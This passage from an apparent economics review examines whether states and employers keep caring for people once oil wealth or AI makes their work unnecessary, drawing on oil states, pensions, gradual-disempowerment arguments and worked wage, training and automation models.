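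This measure partly creates the result, because total wealth includes human capital. Suppose two countries each have natural wealth of 20 and machinery worth 30, but one has human capital of 50 and the other 25. Natural capital is 20 per cent of the first country's wealth and 27 per cent of the second's, so the less educated country looks richer in resources although both have the same natural wealth. Gylfason acknowledges the problem in his estimates for growth but thinks it isn't serious, because other measures, such as the share of the workforce in farming and mining, give similar results. Those measures have much the same weakness, since a country with few educated people will often have a larger share of its workforce on farms.

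Stijns (2001), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 102 countries between 1970 and 1999. He found that countries with more mineral wealth had more education, and that an extra dollar of resource income led to about five cents a year of extra education spending. Gylfason puts the world average for public education spending at just under 5 per cent of national income. So, on Stijns's estimate, governments seem to have spent about the same share of resource income on education as of other income, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rulers stop paying for schools when they have oil.

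Another problem, which Eibl and Hertog point out, is that many studies of health and schooling compare oil states with other countries that have the same income per head. But oil itself raises income, often long before a country has trained doctors and teachers. Equatorial Guinea therefore looks terrible beside a country that grew equally rich through industry. It might be doing better or worse than it would have without oil, but nobody can observe that. The few studies that avoid this comparison tend to find that natural resources improve health and education.

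Later work hasn't settled the matter. Dauvin and Guerreiro, in *The Paradox of Plenty*, combined 1,419 estimates from 69 studies of growth and found a resource curse only in developing countries. *Natural Resources and Development*, which covers 130 countries from 1990 to 2019, finds that resource income raises income per head, mainly in countries already very rich. But growth is only loosely connected with how rulers treat people. A study of health in 48 African countries from 2000 to 2023, also called *The Paradox of Plenty*, finds that resource income goes with better health up to a point and worse health beyond it. Gylfason's 2025 review, *Natural Resources and Education*, still concludes that schooling may suffer, but puts more weight on conflict, corruption and weak democracy.

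Overall, the evidence suggests that how rulers treat people whose work they don't need depends heavily on politics, and that the treatment can be very bad. It doesn't support a rule that rulers neglect such people.

### Pensioners and people unable to work

Rich democracies spend a great deal on people who will never work again. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, spent an average of 7.7 per cent of national income on public pensions for old people and surviving spouses, up from 6.6 per cent in 2000. Governments spent more on these pensions than on schools and universities, and they spent roughly another 2 per cent of national income on people who were ill or disabled. Around 2020, the average income of people over 65 was 88 per cent of the average for the whole population. About 14 per cent of them lived on less than half the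 median income, compared with 11 per cent of people of all ages.

Some of this spending may increase output. The promise of a pension can draw people into taxed jobs, and treatment gets some disabled people back to work. But a government interested only in output would have little reason to pay retired workers their pensions, except to convince younger workers that they will get theirs.

Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures. This makes it harder to explain pensions by votes, even though old people are numerous and vote at high rates, and workers close to retirement have similar interests. Dictators may use pensions to buy consent. Otto von Bismarck, who introduced Germany's national pension in 1889, hoped it would draw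 workers away from the socialists, much as Qaboos hoped to draw Omanis away from the rebels.

Working people also have selfish reasons to support pensions and disability benefits. They expect to grow old, they may become disabled, and they might otherwise have to support their parents. This insurance motive is weaker for conditions people are born with, because most voters know they don't have them, though they may worry that their children could.

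South Korea's experience suggests that votes and family ties aren't enough to keep old people out of poverty. About 40 per cent of Koreans over 65 were poor by the same measure around 2020, even though they had been able to vote in free elections since 1987 and children there traditionally support their parents. The national pension began only in 1988, so many of them had paid in for a few years or not at all.

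American disability benefits also favour people who have paid in. In 2026 a disabled worker who has paid in enough receives about $1,630 a month on average. Someone equally unable to work who hasn't paid in enough can get at most $994 a month from the main federal scheme for poor disabled people, and generally loses it by saving more than $2,000. The government pays more to the person who used to work, even though both can vote, both have families, and their work is now worth the same to it.

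### The work these states still depend on

Even oil states depend on some people's work. They need engineers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Repression can fail if the army changes sides, so rulers have more reason to buy consent. Oil income also depends on work done abroad, because foreign buyers can afford oil only when people in their own countries produce something. A ruler who expects the oil to run out has a reason to educate future taxpayers. Oman, for example, plans to begin taxing high personal incomes in 2028.

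In the Gulf, the state often does not look after the people who do most of the work. Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and many build roads and towers for low pay in dangerous heat. Citizens receive free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs, even though the economy needs their work much less. Employers can replace a foreign labourer cheaply, and the state can send home anyone who protests. Citizens have a claim on the oil money because they belong to the country, and the rulers cannot easily send them away.

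Pensions show that a state will support millions of people whose work it no longer needs. But those people earned their claims while it still needed their work, and they also depend on other people's jobs, because most OECD governments pay pensions largely out of taxes and contributions on current wages.

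## 1983 to 2026: the argument that machines will end the reason to care for workers

Oil states and pensioners still live on somebody's work. The argument about AI concerns what would happen if machines did all the work, a question economists asked long before computers. David Ricardo, who had seen power looms change the cotton trade while he was a member of Parliament, wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines did all the work, there would be no demand for labour (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Ricardo was thinking of jobs and wages. Recent writers add that if nobody needs people's work, employers and governments also lose a reason to keep people fed, healthy and educated.

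### Workers and horses

Writers on this question often compare workers to horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1983) told American engineers that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as horses lost theirs on farms until tractors had replaced them all. His opening lines, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, show that he expected the electronic chip to advance the economy at least as much as the steam engine had.

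In an article of the same year, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, Leontief also argued that competitive markets had distributed income favourably to workers since the nineteenth century only because that century's technology made labour more important in production. If he was right, a different technology could end this even if markets worked exactly as before.

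The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* that horses were slaughtered once their work was worth less than their feed. Suppose a carthorse eats £20 of feed a year and does work worth £30. Its owner will feed it and pay a vet to keep it working. If a lorry can do the same work for £15, the horse's work is worth only £15, which doesn't cover its feed.

In the nutrition theory, landless labourers are in the same position. Nobody hires them once a machine can do their work for less than it costs to feed them.

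The number of working horses in Britain more than tripled during the age of steam before it fell. Clark's 2006 draft makes the decline sound steadier, putting the number at about one million in the early nineteenth century and saying that most had gone a hundred years later. His published text, quoted on the page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, gives a peak of 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled wagons over short distances, ploughed fields and worked in the pits. The internal combustion engine displaced them, but only slowly on farms. England and Wales had nearly a million working farm horses in 1910 and still had 549,000 in 1939. *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the farm tractor, also notes how long horses and tractors worked side by side.

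So anyone judging in 1900 by the previous eighty years would have concluded that engines create work for horses. People who expect AI to create enough new jobs because earlier machines did are relying on the same kind of evidence. It may still be good evidence, since people, unlike carthorses, can learn a new trade. Clark used horses as a contrast with people. Unskilled workers had gained more than anyone from the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, and the share of income going to owners of land and capital had fallen from half or more to less than a quarter. But he didn't think that record guaranteed that growth would stay so benign.

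### Who stops caring, and why

In 2018 Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave a reason why machines might replace people as they replaced horses. (Stiglitz had earlier helped develop both the nutrition theory and the theory that firms pay more so that workers have more to lose if dismissed.) Past machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones. A calculator did the sums, for example, but somebody still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues, who build on Korinek and Stiglitz, point out that AI increasingly does both. Korinek and Stiglitz called such technology "worker-replacing".

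A government could make up for lost wages by taxing the owners of the machines and sharing out the money. In 2025, however, Carvalho questioned whether it would still have a reason to. So did Kulveit and colleagues, and so did Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*.

| | Who loses a reason to care | What the reason was | How AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | Economic and political elites | They needed skilled workers and feared unrest | Robots do the work, and surveillance prevents revolt |
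| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, states and cultures | Each needed people to keep it going | Competition pushes each to replace people with AI |
| Drago and Laine | Firms and states | People brought in profits and taxes, and could vote or rebel | Income comes from AI, as it comes from oil in a rentier state |

Drago and Laine's example of a caring employer is a Silicon Valley company that offers free meals and does its programmers' laundry. The company pays for this because programmers are scarce and might otherwise join a competitor. Nobody seriously thinks, Drago and Laine write, that clean laundry multiplies revenue. Such care comes from workers' bargaining power, and depends more on the cost of replacing them than on whether good treatment makes them more productive. AI could end it even if well-treated programmers still write better code, because a company that can buy their skill as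 software, and copy it as often as needed, no longer has to compete for them.

Bargaining power also explains the case of Jamaica's sugar estates, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument handles badly. They argue that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. They accept that societies have done abhorrent things, but reply that the need for people set limits, and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. But Jamaica's sugar estates needed people as much as any business, and survived for over a century by replacing those who died. Being needed protected people much less when an owner could force them to work and replace them cheaply than when they could leave, refuse or demand payment.

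Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state relies on people as soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. A government has to avoid angering its own police and army too much, since they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Judges and clerks have some discretion in applying the law, which can soften a harsh rule. AI could do all of this work, and it would have no family among the people it policed.

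Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because oil states still need engineers and soldiers, and their oil will run out. AI will keep improving and won't run out, and in time it could do the engineers' and soldiers' work too. These differences also limit what the experience of oil states can prove about AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They would take it as a sign that the process had begun if taxes on AI companies provided as large a share of revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). In the average OECD country, all corporate taxes together made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022.

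This is a rough test, because Norway depends on oil to that extent and still treats its people very well.

Carvalho's rich families deal even less with other people. Today, a family that owns a car factory has to hire workers, sell cars and spend the profit on food, clothes and household staff. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make more robots to grow its food, make its clothes and clean its house. It would then need no workers or customers. It would also pay no corporate, payroll, income or sales tax on any of this, because nothing changes hands, so the state would lose revenue it might have used to support everybody else.

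Carvalho compares this family with a feudal lord, who did not believe in equality but was bound by custom to his steward, clerk, blacksmith and peasants, and depended on their work. A family served by robots would have no such ties. This is the extreme version of a scenario that Carvalho considers unlikely, and it assumes that machines can supply nearly everything from one estate. Even very rich people may prefer to buy from specialists who make each thing better and more cheaply, and a government could tax those sales.

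Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas and customs as a bit like organisms that need a human host. A recipe spreads because it feeds people. A harmful custom can spread too, but if it does enough damage, the community that follows it declines and the custom declines as well. If AI systems come to write, recommend and pass on most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely no matter how much it harmed people.

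The old limit was loose. Tobacco companies spent decades persuading people to smoke, and smokers lived long enough to buy plenty of cigarettes and pass on the habit. Culture also affects employers' reason to care for workers less than firms and states do, though it influences what voters think they owe one another.

### Control that people exercise, and care that nobody asks for

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large systems working in their interest. The explicit way includes voting, boycotting, striking, giving to charity and choosing what to buy. The implicit way comes from the system's need for people. For example, a mine owner treats sick miners because absences cost money, without anyone having to vote or strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way may well be more important, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without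 it.

Strikes and boycotts both depend on the value of people's work. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and shoppers can influence firms because they have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI made people's work worthless, strikes would lose their force at once, and boycotts would lose theirs as people's savings ran out. Votes don't depend on work in this way, because the law counts a surgeon's vote the same as that of someone who has never had a job. Elections still need officials who count the votes honestly and soldiers who accept the result.

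The change could begin before any machine is good enough to take over. Firms that expect to automate a job see less point in training people for it, and young people see less point in learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Fewer people then have the skill, so firms have more reason to automate. Carvalho gives the example of a school pupil considering learning to program. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85 per cent of entrants in coding competitions, while its predecessor had been about as good as the median entrant. If that news put many pupils off learning to program, AlphaCode 2 might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved.

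Similarly, farmers in England and Wales were breeding fewer horses in the first decade of the twentieth century, although the number of working farm horses didn't begin its long decline until about 1910.

Carvalho thinks a fall in skill could spread, because people learn from classmates, colleagues and neighbours as well as from teachers. Someone who never does the dull early work of a profession may also be unable to do the harder work later, or to judge whether a machine has done it well. But he reports one case in which skill rose instead. After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. Lee had already retired, saying that even the best human player could no longer be the best. Go players, however, have reasons to improve other than pay, which trainee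 accountants may lack.

### Less powerful, or actually worse off

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two outcomes that other writers often treat as one. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. The difference can depend on prices, as in these invented figures.

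| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the whole economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's income | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| People's share of output | 60% | 9% | 9% |
| Cost of the food, housing and energy they need | 30 | 30 | 120 |

People have the same income in the middle and last columns. In the middle column, they can buy everything they need and have twice as much left over as today. In the last, they can't cover the basics because AI companies have bid up the price of land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues add that producers might stop making some goods for people if serving AI businesses paid better. Other things, such as entertainment, could be almost free in the same economy, so a household might have all the films it wants and still be unable to afford a flat.

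Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Many now produce more elaborate traditional art than before and share it more widely, but have little influence over the states they live in. Kulveit and colleagues consider a loss of control on that scale an enormous loss for humanity even if nobody becomes poorer. They may be right, but losing control isn't the same as a fall in health, nutrition, skill or income. To conclude that human welfare will fall, one needs a reason to expect the last column of the table instead of the middle one, or a reason why the middle one wouldn't last. They give a reason why it wouldn't last, which is that people who no longer influence markets or governments have no way to object if prices start to move against them.

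The three texts differ on whether there would be a boom. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, mostly imagine a very wealthy economy in which most people get little of the wealth. Carvalho thinks measured output could shrink, because families who live off their own robots would buy and sell little and nobody else would have money to spend.

### Customers, shares and votes

A common objection is that firms can't make money if nobody can afford their products. This challenges the third step of the claim, because the need for customers would be another reason to keep people well off. It doesn't dispute the second step, that AI removes the need for workers.

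A single firm never had much reason to pay its workers well so that they could buy its products. Most of what workers spend goes to other companies, so each firm would like the others to pay well. People still say that Henry Ford paid five dollars a day so that his men could buy his cars, but the raise came to about $800 a year per man, over 300 working days, and a Model T cost $550 in 1914. Even if every worker had bought a new one every year, and the cars had cost nothing to make, Ford would have lost $250 a year per man. He needed the raise to pay for itself in the factory.

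Firms could solve this together by supporting a state that taxes them all and gives the money to the public. But they would be paying for their own sales. If a company pays £100 in tax and its customers spend all of it on its goods, which cost £70 to make, the company gets its £100 back but is £70 worse off. It gains only if much of the money its customers spend comes from taxes on others. Makers of cheap consumer goods therefore have a reason to support such a tax, while chip makers have very little.

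Drago and Laine reply that the economy could function without mass consumption. Companies would sell land, energy, chips and robots to each other and to governments, and production would serve whatever the owners wanted, perhaps a colony on Mars or a very comfortable life. They accept that firms might depend on ordinary consumers for a short time. Their argument counters the claim that an economy without mass customers is impossible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

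Unlike horses, people can also own things. In a rich country, shares, houses and pension funds could support them without wages, as a plot of land supports a smallholder. If AI made shares ten times as valuable and they paid 3 per cent a year, a household with £50,000 in shares today would receive £15,000 a year, nearly enough to live on if prices stayed the same. A household with £2,000 in shares today would receive £600 a year.

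So ownership protects people in proportion to what they already have, and many have almost nothing. It also matters which shares they own. Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to take over much of the rest of the economy, or to take much of its profit. Once a firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its business around an AI system, the supplier can raise the price until it takes most of the firm's profit. A pension fund that holds shares in ordinary companies would lose money on them, but it could also hold shares in AI suppliers, some of the biggest of which are listed on the stock market. Carvalho also considers the possibility that powerful AI is cheap and easy to copy, in which case no supplier could charge so much.

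The owners of AI depend on the law to protect their property. Most people in a democracy would lose if those owners kept everything, and they could vote for a government that would tax the owners. Rich democracies also already support pensioners and people who can't work, as the last section described. Both are reasons to doubt the third step and to expect that people whose work nobody needs would still be cared for.

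Kulveit and colleagues have two replies. The first is that a state which hands out the money gains power over the people who live on it. A government now needs its citizens' taxes and has to keep their cooperation. If citizens need the government's payments but it doesn't need their taxes, they are in a weaker position to complain. Using the state to fix the economy therefore makes people depend on the state continuing to act in their interest.

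Their other reply is that elections bind a government partly because a ruler who ignores the result needs thousands of people to cooperate. This seems to me the more serious reply, though it has not been established.

A government that wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to obey it and clerks to keep working. If machines do those jobs and obey whoever controls them, the government could stay without having to persuade anyone.

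There is some evidence that technology already helps governments resist their people. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. China also exports the systems, often to weak democracies and other autocracies. Such technology makes it harder to rely on the fear of revolt that moved Oman's rulers to build clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that such concessions would last in any case, because a ruler can always return to repression. But Oman's government kept its services after it beat the rebels.

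The evidence is much thinner for established democracies. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear, and worry that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. Only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Most of the rest don't have an effective vote now, so AI could not take that protection away from them.

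### Generous owners, and AI that still needs people

Another objection to the third step is that owners might look after people because they want to. This objection becomes stronger as the economy grows. Suppose it takes half of today's output to give everyone a decent life. If output rises fiftyfold and the price of necessities stays the same, it would take only 1 per cent. A few owners who cared a little could pay for that themselves.

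Carvalho answers that people care about those they live and work among. If the rich no longer meet anyone else at work, or no longer see themselves as part of the same nation, their sympathy may fade. This is plausible but hardly certain, since people give money to strangers on other continents.

Drago and Laine raise the further difficulty that generosity could be expensive for a state with rivals. A country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income has less to invest and may fall behind. Suppose its economy grows by 18 per cent a year and that of an initially equal-sized rival grows by 20 per cent. After 30 years the generous country's economy is 143 times its original size and the rival's is 237 times, so the generous country has only about 60 per cent of the rival's output. The generous country's people still live extremely well, unless the rival uses its lead to conquer or coerce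 them. The cost also shrinks over time, because a fixed standard of living takes up a smaller share of a growing economy. Fear of falling behind is therefore a stronger reason to neglect people early on than later.

The remaining objection is to the second step. AI need not remove the reason to care for workers if companies build it to work with people, so that a healthier or better-trained person still gets more out of it. In 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommended this approach, which they called pro-worker AI. Carvalho also thinks AI that complements human abilities will be critical to preventing a collapse in skill.

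Employers will choose whichever is cheaper, human labour or AI, and the law often favours AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker earns £30,000 and the employer pays another £5,000 in contributions. An AI system that does the job for £33,000 is cheaper for the employer, even though it costs more than the worker's salary. Taxing both equally would save the job in this case, but not if the system cost £3,000.

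Carvalho describes earlier automation as pushing people up a ladder, from physical work to work that needs thought, and suspects that there may be no higher rungs left. If AI can do every task alone for less, employers will choose it over tools designed to need a human partner, unless a government bans or taxes AI that works alone. That limits how much anyone can achieve by steering AI toward tools that need people.

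Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI won't necessarily serve people just because it reliably does what its users intend. Each system could follow its owner's instructions to cut costs or win a contract, and the combined result could still be an economy in which most people aren't needed. They think people might not manage to agree to prevent this, even with honest and capable AI advisers to help them see it coming, because each company and country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't, and the companies that gained would use their money to influence the law and public opinion. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

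Carvalho is more willing to propose remedies. He wants competition law to limit how much of the economy any company can control, some legislators to be chosen by lottery, and countries outside the United States to own their own AI systems. He thinks slowing the technology down would be unwise and nearly impossible, but he wants governments to act soon, before the people who gain from AI are rich and organised enough to stop them.

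## 2024 to 2026: what economic models imply once AI can do the same work

An employer who can buy the same work from AI for less will stop hiring people. Adding AI to the three earlier worked examples, on food, training and the threat of dismissal, gives a rough idea of how much cheaper AI must be and what happens to pay and training before hiring stops. The figures in those examples are invented. Since 2024 economists have published full models of the same change, and some of their results look quite different.

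### AI in the nutrition example

In the nutrition example, a labourer on a daily wage of $w$ delivers $\sqrt{w-4}$ units of work. The employer pays least per unit at a wage of 8, when each unit costs 4. Suppose the employer can also buy work from an AI system at a price of $m$ a unit. The employer hires people at 8 if $m$ is above 4, and hires nobody if $m$ is below 4. Labourers can't win the work back by accepting less than 8, because each unit of their work would then cost the employer more.

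Many workers earn far more than the lowest wage because employers compete for them. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes economic history in terms of scarcity. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so most people earned just enough to survive. Labour then became the scarce input, and its marginal product rose about twentyfold in rich countries. Korinek expects this scarcity to end with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He assumes that robots will soon do the physical tasks.

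In the example, employers short of labour might pay 20 a day. At that wage a labourer delivers 4 units, so each unit costs 5. Once employers can buy AI, they won't pay people more per unit than AI costs.

| Price of AI per unit of work | Highest daily wage | Work delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 20 | 4.00 |
| 4.24 | 12 | 2.83 |
| 4.08 | 10 | 2.45 |
| 4.00 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 3.90 | no job | 0 |

When the price of AI falls by a fifth, from 5 to 4, pay falls by three-fifths. Near the wage that minimizes the cost per unit, even a large pay cut saves very little on each unit, so people must accept much lower pay to compete with a slightly cheaper machine. At a wage of 8, cutting pay can't reduce the cost per unit any further, so any further fall in the price of AI ends their jobs.

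People can also lose their jobs even if AI gets no cheaper. Data centres compete with farms and homes for land and energy. If this raises the cost of subsistence from 4 to 5, the cheapest wage rises to 10 and the lowest unit cost to 4.47. (For a subsistence cost of $a$, these are $2a$ and $2\sqrt{a}$.) An AI system that costs 4.20 a unit was too expensive before but is now cheaper than a person. However, more expensive energy also makes AI more expensive to run, and people would keep their jobs if this pushed the price of AI above 4.47.

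A state could help people compete with AI by covering part or all of their subsistence. A labourer who receives 2 a day from the state can work for as little as 2.83 a unit, like the earlier smallholder with an income of 2 from land. One who receives the full 4 can work at any price, however cheap AI becomes, because they no longer need the wage to eat, though that wage might be tiny.

### Fewer jobs at the same pay

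Often AI can replace some of an employer's workers but not all of them. Let $N$ be the number of workers, $e(w)$ the work each delivers, $M$ the amount of AI work and $F$ the value of what the firm makes from both:

$$\text{profit} = F\big(N e(w),\, M\big) - wN - mM$$

Whatever the form of $F$, the employer wants each unit of human work at the lowest cost, so the best wage is still 8. The price of AI affects only how many people the employer hires at that wage. For example, suppose a firm's output is $(\sqrt{E} + \sqrt{M})^2$, where $E$ is the total work its people deliver.

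| Price of AI | Output the firm can sell | People hired | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 400 | 22 | 8 |
| 2 | 900 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 75 | 8 |

If sales stay the same, 28 people lose their jobs when AI becomes cheaper. If lower costs increase the firm's sales enough, it hires extra people. In every row, people with jobs eat equally well.

This result assumes that a better-fed worker adds the same amount of labour however much machinery the firm has. Bliss and Stern did not believe this was true of highly automated production. When a few people are essential to running a lot of machinery, spending on them can rise.

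Suppose spending an extra £1,000 a year on a control-room operator's rest, health care and training lowers the chance of a serious mistake that year by 4 percentage points, and each further £1,000 lowers it by half as much as the last. If a mistake costs £30,000, the first £1,000 saves £1,200 and the second saves £600, so the employer spends £1,000. If the operator later runs ten times as much machinery and a mistake costs £300,000, the employer spends £4,000. But the employer would also gain far more than before from a machine that could do the job without mistakes.

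The people who check AI's work could be in this position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth. In its model, firms that run many AI agents without enough human oversight produce work that looks useful but does damage. If AI learns to check other AI reliably, human checkers lose their position too.

### Workers whom AI replaces, and workers who build it

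*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents the published model closest to the example with a price for AI. The model divides workers into three groups by their relation to AI.

| Workers | Examples | Wage as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace them | Customer-service staff, routine coders | Falls, following the price of AI |
| Firms need them to build AI | Machine-learning engineers | Rises faster than total output |
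| AI helps but can't replace them | Doctors, teachers | Rises in line with total output |

In this model, the people AI can replace stay employed but take lower pay, and some move into work that helps produce AI, such as training and testing it. Builders gain because other firms have to compete with AI companies to hire them. If builders' pay makes up half the cost of producing AI, the model implies that each doubling of AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of a builder's wage to a replaceable worker's wage. This holds during the transition, regardless of each group's size.

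Because total output grows, a government could tax the builders and leave everyone better off than before AI. Keeping the replaced workers' consumption at its old level would require a tax rate that rises at first and can later fall, but the rate would have to keep rising to stop their share of output from falling. A government could also tax AI itself. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds this worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs. If a single company controls AI, it charges more, so the replaced workers lose less but total output is lower.

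Jackson and Kanik make two important assumptions. The first is that workers can live on any wage, whereas in the nutrition example nobody can work on less than 4 a day. The second is that AI companies will always need human engineers to build AI. If AI could build AI, it would replace those engineers too.

### Training before the machine arrives

The earlier training course cost £10,000 and brought the firm £3,000 a year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly chance that the worker quits, it was worth £20,000 to the firm. The automation hazard $h$, the yearly probability that a machine takes over the job, reduces the value in the same way as quitting:

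$$V = \frac{3{,}000}{0.05 + 0.10 + h}$$

| Automation hazard | Value of the training to the firm |
|---|---|
| 0% | £20,000 |
| 5% | £15,000 |
| 15% | £10,000 |
| 20% | £8,570 |
| 50% | £4,620 |

The firm breaks even on the course if the machine has a 15 per cent chance of arriving each year. At 20 per cent, it will not pay for the course, even though the machine is on average five years away. It would still pay for a £4,000 course at 50 per cent, so the longest and most expensive training disappears first. The decision depends on what the firm expects, so a firm that wrongly expects a machine will also cut training.

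AI can also make the training more valuable while the job lasts. If it raises the firm's yearly gain from £3,000 to more than £3,500, the course is worth paying for even at a hazard of 20 per cent. A firm could also move a trained worker to another job when a machine takes over the old one. If the training kept half its value there, the course would be worth £12,000 at the start, again more than it costs.

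### Pay falls for workers AI has not replaced

In the example about idling, the extra pay that gave workers something to lose was

$$\frac{e}{q}(a + b + r) = \frac{10}{0.5}(0.8 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 20$$

where $q$ is the rate at which employers catch idle workers, $a$ the rate at which jobless people find work, and $b$ the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than idling. AI can change all three.

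| Change | Extra pay | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 40 |
| AI supervision doubles $q$ to 1 | 10 | 30 |
| AI takes jobs elsewhere, and $a$ falls to 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Both of these changes | 5 | 25 |
| A 20% automation hazard raises $b$ to 0.35 | 24 | 44 |

Software that monitors a clerk's screen cuts pay just as better supervision did in the earlier example. Pay falls by the same amount if AI replaces people in other offices, because a dismissed clerk would then take an average of 40 months to find a job instead of 15.

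The last row shows the opposite effect. Workers who already expect to lose their jobs to a machine have less reason to fear dismissal, so the employer has to pay them more to keep them working. That higher wage gives the employer another reason to buy the machine.

These are the effects before anyone else reacts. If pay falls, firms may hire more people, which makes jobs easier to find and pushes pay partway back up.

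### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a set of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are strong complements, meaning that doing more of one adds little to output without more of the others.

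When machines take over a task, the economy becomes more productive, which tends to raise wages by making the tasks that only people can do more valuable. But people also have to crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down.

If $\Phi$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, one simple version of the model gives output as

$$Y = \frac{1}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

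as long as labour is scarcer than capital in the tasks each of them does. The table applies this to one unit of labour, with invented amounts of capital.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Labour's share of output | Wage with 9 units of capital | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.25 | 75% | 3.24 | 90% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 25% | 4.00 | 50% |
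| 90% or more | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 | 10% |

With 3 units of capital, wages have collapsed by the time people are essential for only a quarter of all tasks. So many people are then available for so few human tasks that labour is no scarcer than capital, and a person earns only what a machine earns. With 9 units, human work is still scarce at that point and wages are four times as high as with 3. Workers therefore do better if investment in machines keeps ahead of the number of tasks machines can do, although more investment no longer helps them once machines can do everything.

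Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, and machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining ones, so output and wages grow forever at about the pace of the past century. Machines can do every task within 20 years in the second scenario and within 5 years in the third. In these two, output grows up to about ten times as fast as in the first, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

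In the fourth, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. An employer's reason to keep people fit and trained could weaken and return in the same way, but its return would not make up for the ten years a worker might have gone without treatment.

Slowing automation can keep wages higher in this model, but the output society gives up grows every year. If some people's skills are harder to automate than others', a shrinking group of workers earns more and more while wages fall for most others.

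### Work after AI can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, but he finds that wages as a whole end up no lower than they were before AI. In his model, AI needs a certain amount of computing capacity, or compute, to do each task. Compute is limited, so a person who does a task frees some of it for other uses, and the person's wage equals the value of the compute saved.

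He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't need to. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth the compute.

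If every task is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

where $Q$ is the amount of compute, $H$ the number of people, $c$ the compute needed to replace one person's work and $A$ the output from one unit of compute. Suppose there are 100 people, with $c = 10$ and $A = 2$, so each earns 20.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Fall in output if half the people stop working |
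|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 99,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

The title of Restrepo's paper comes from the last column. If half of all workers stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but hardly anyone would notice in his AGI economy. That economy grows with compute, while wages stay the same.

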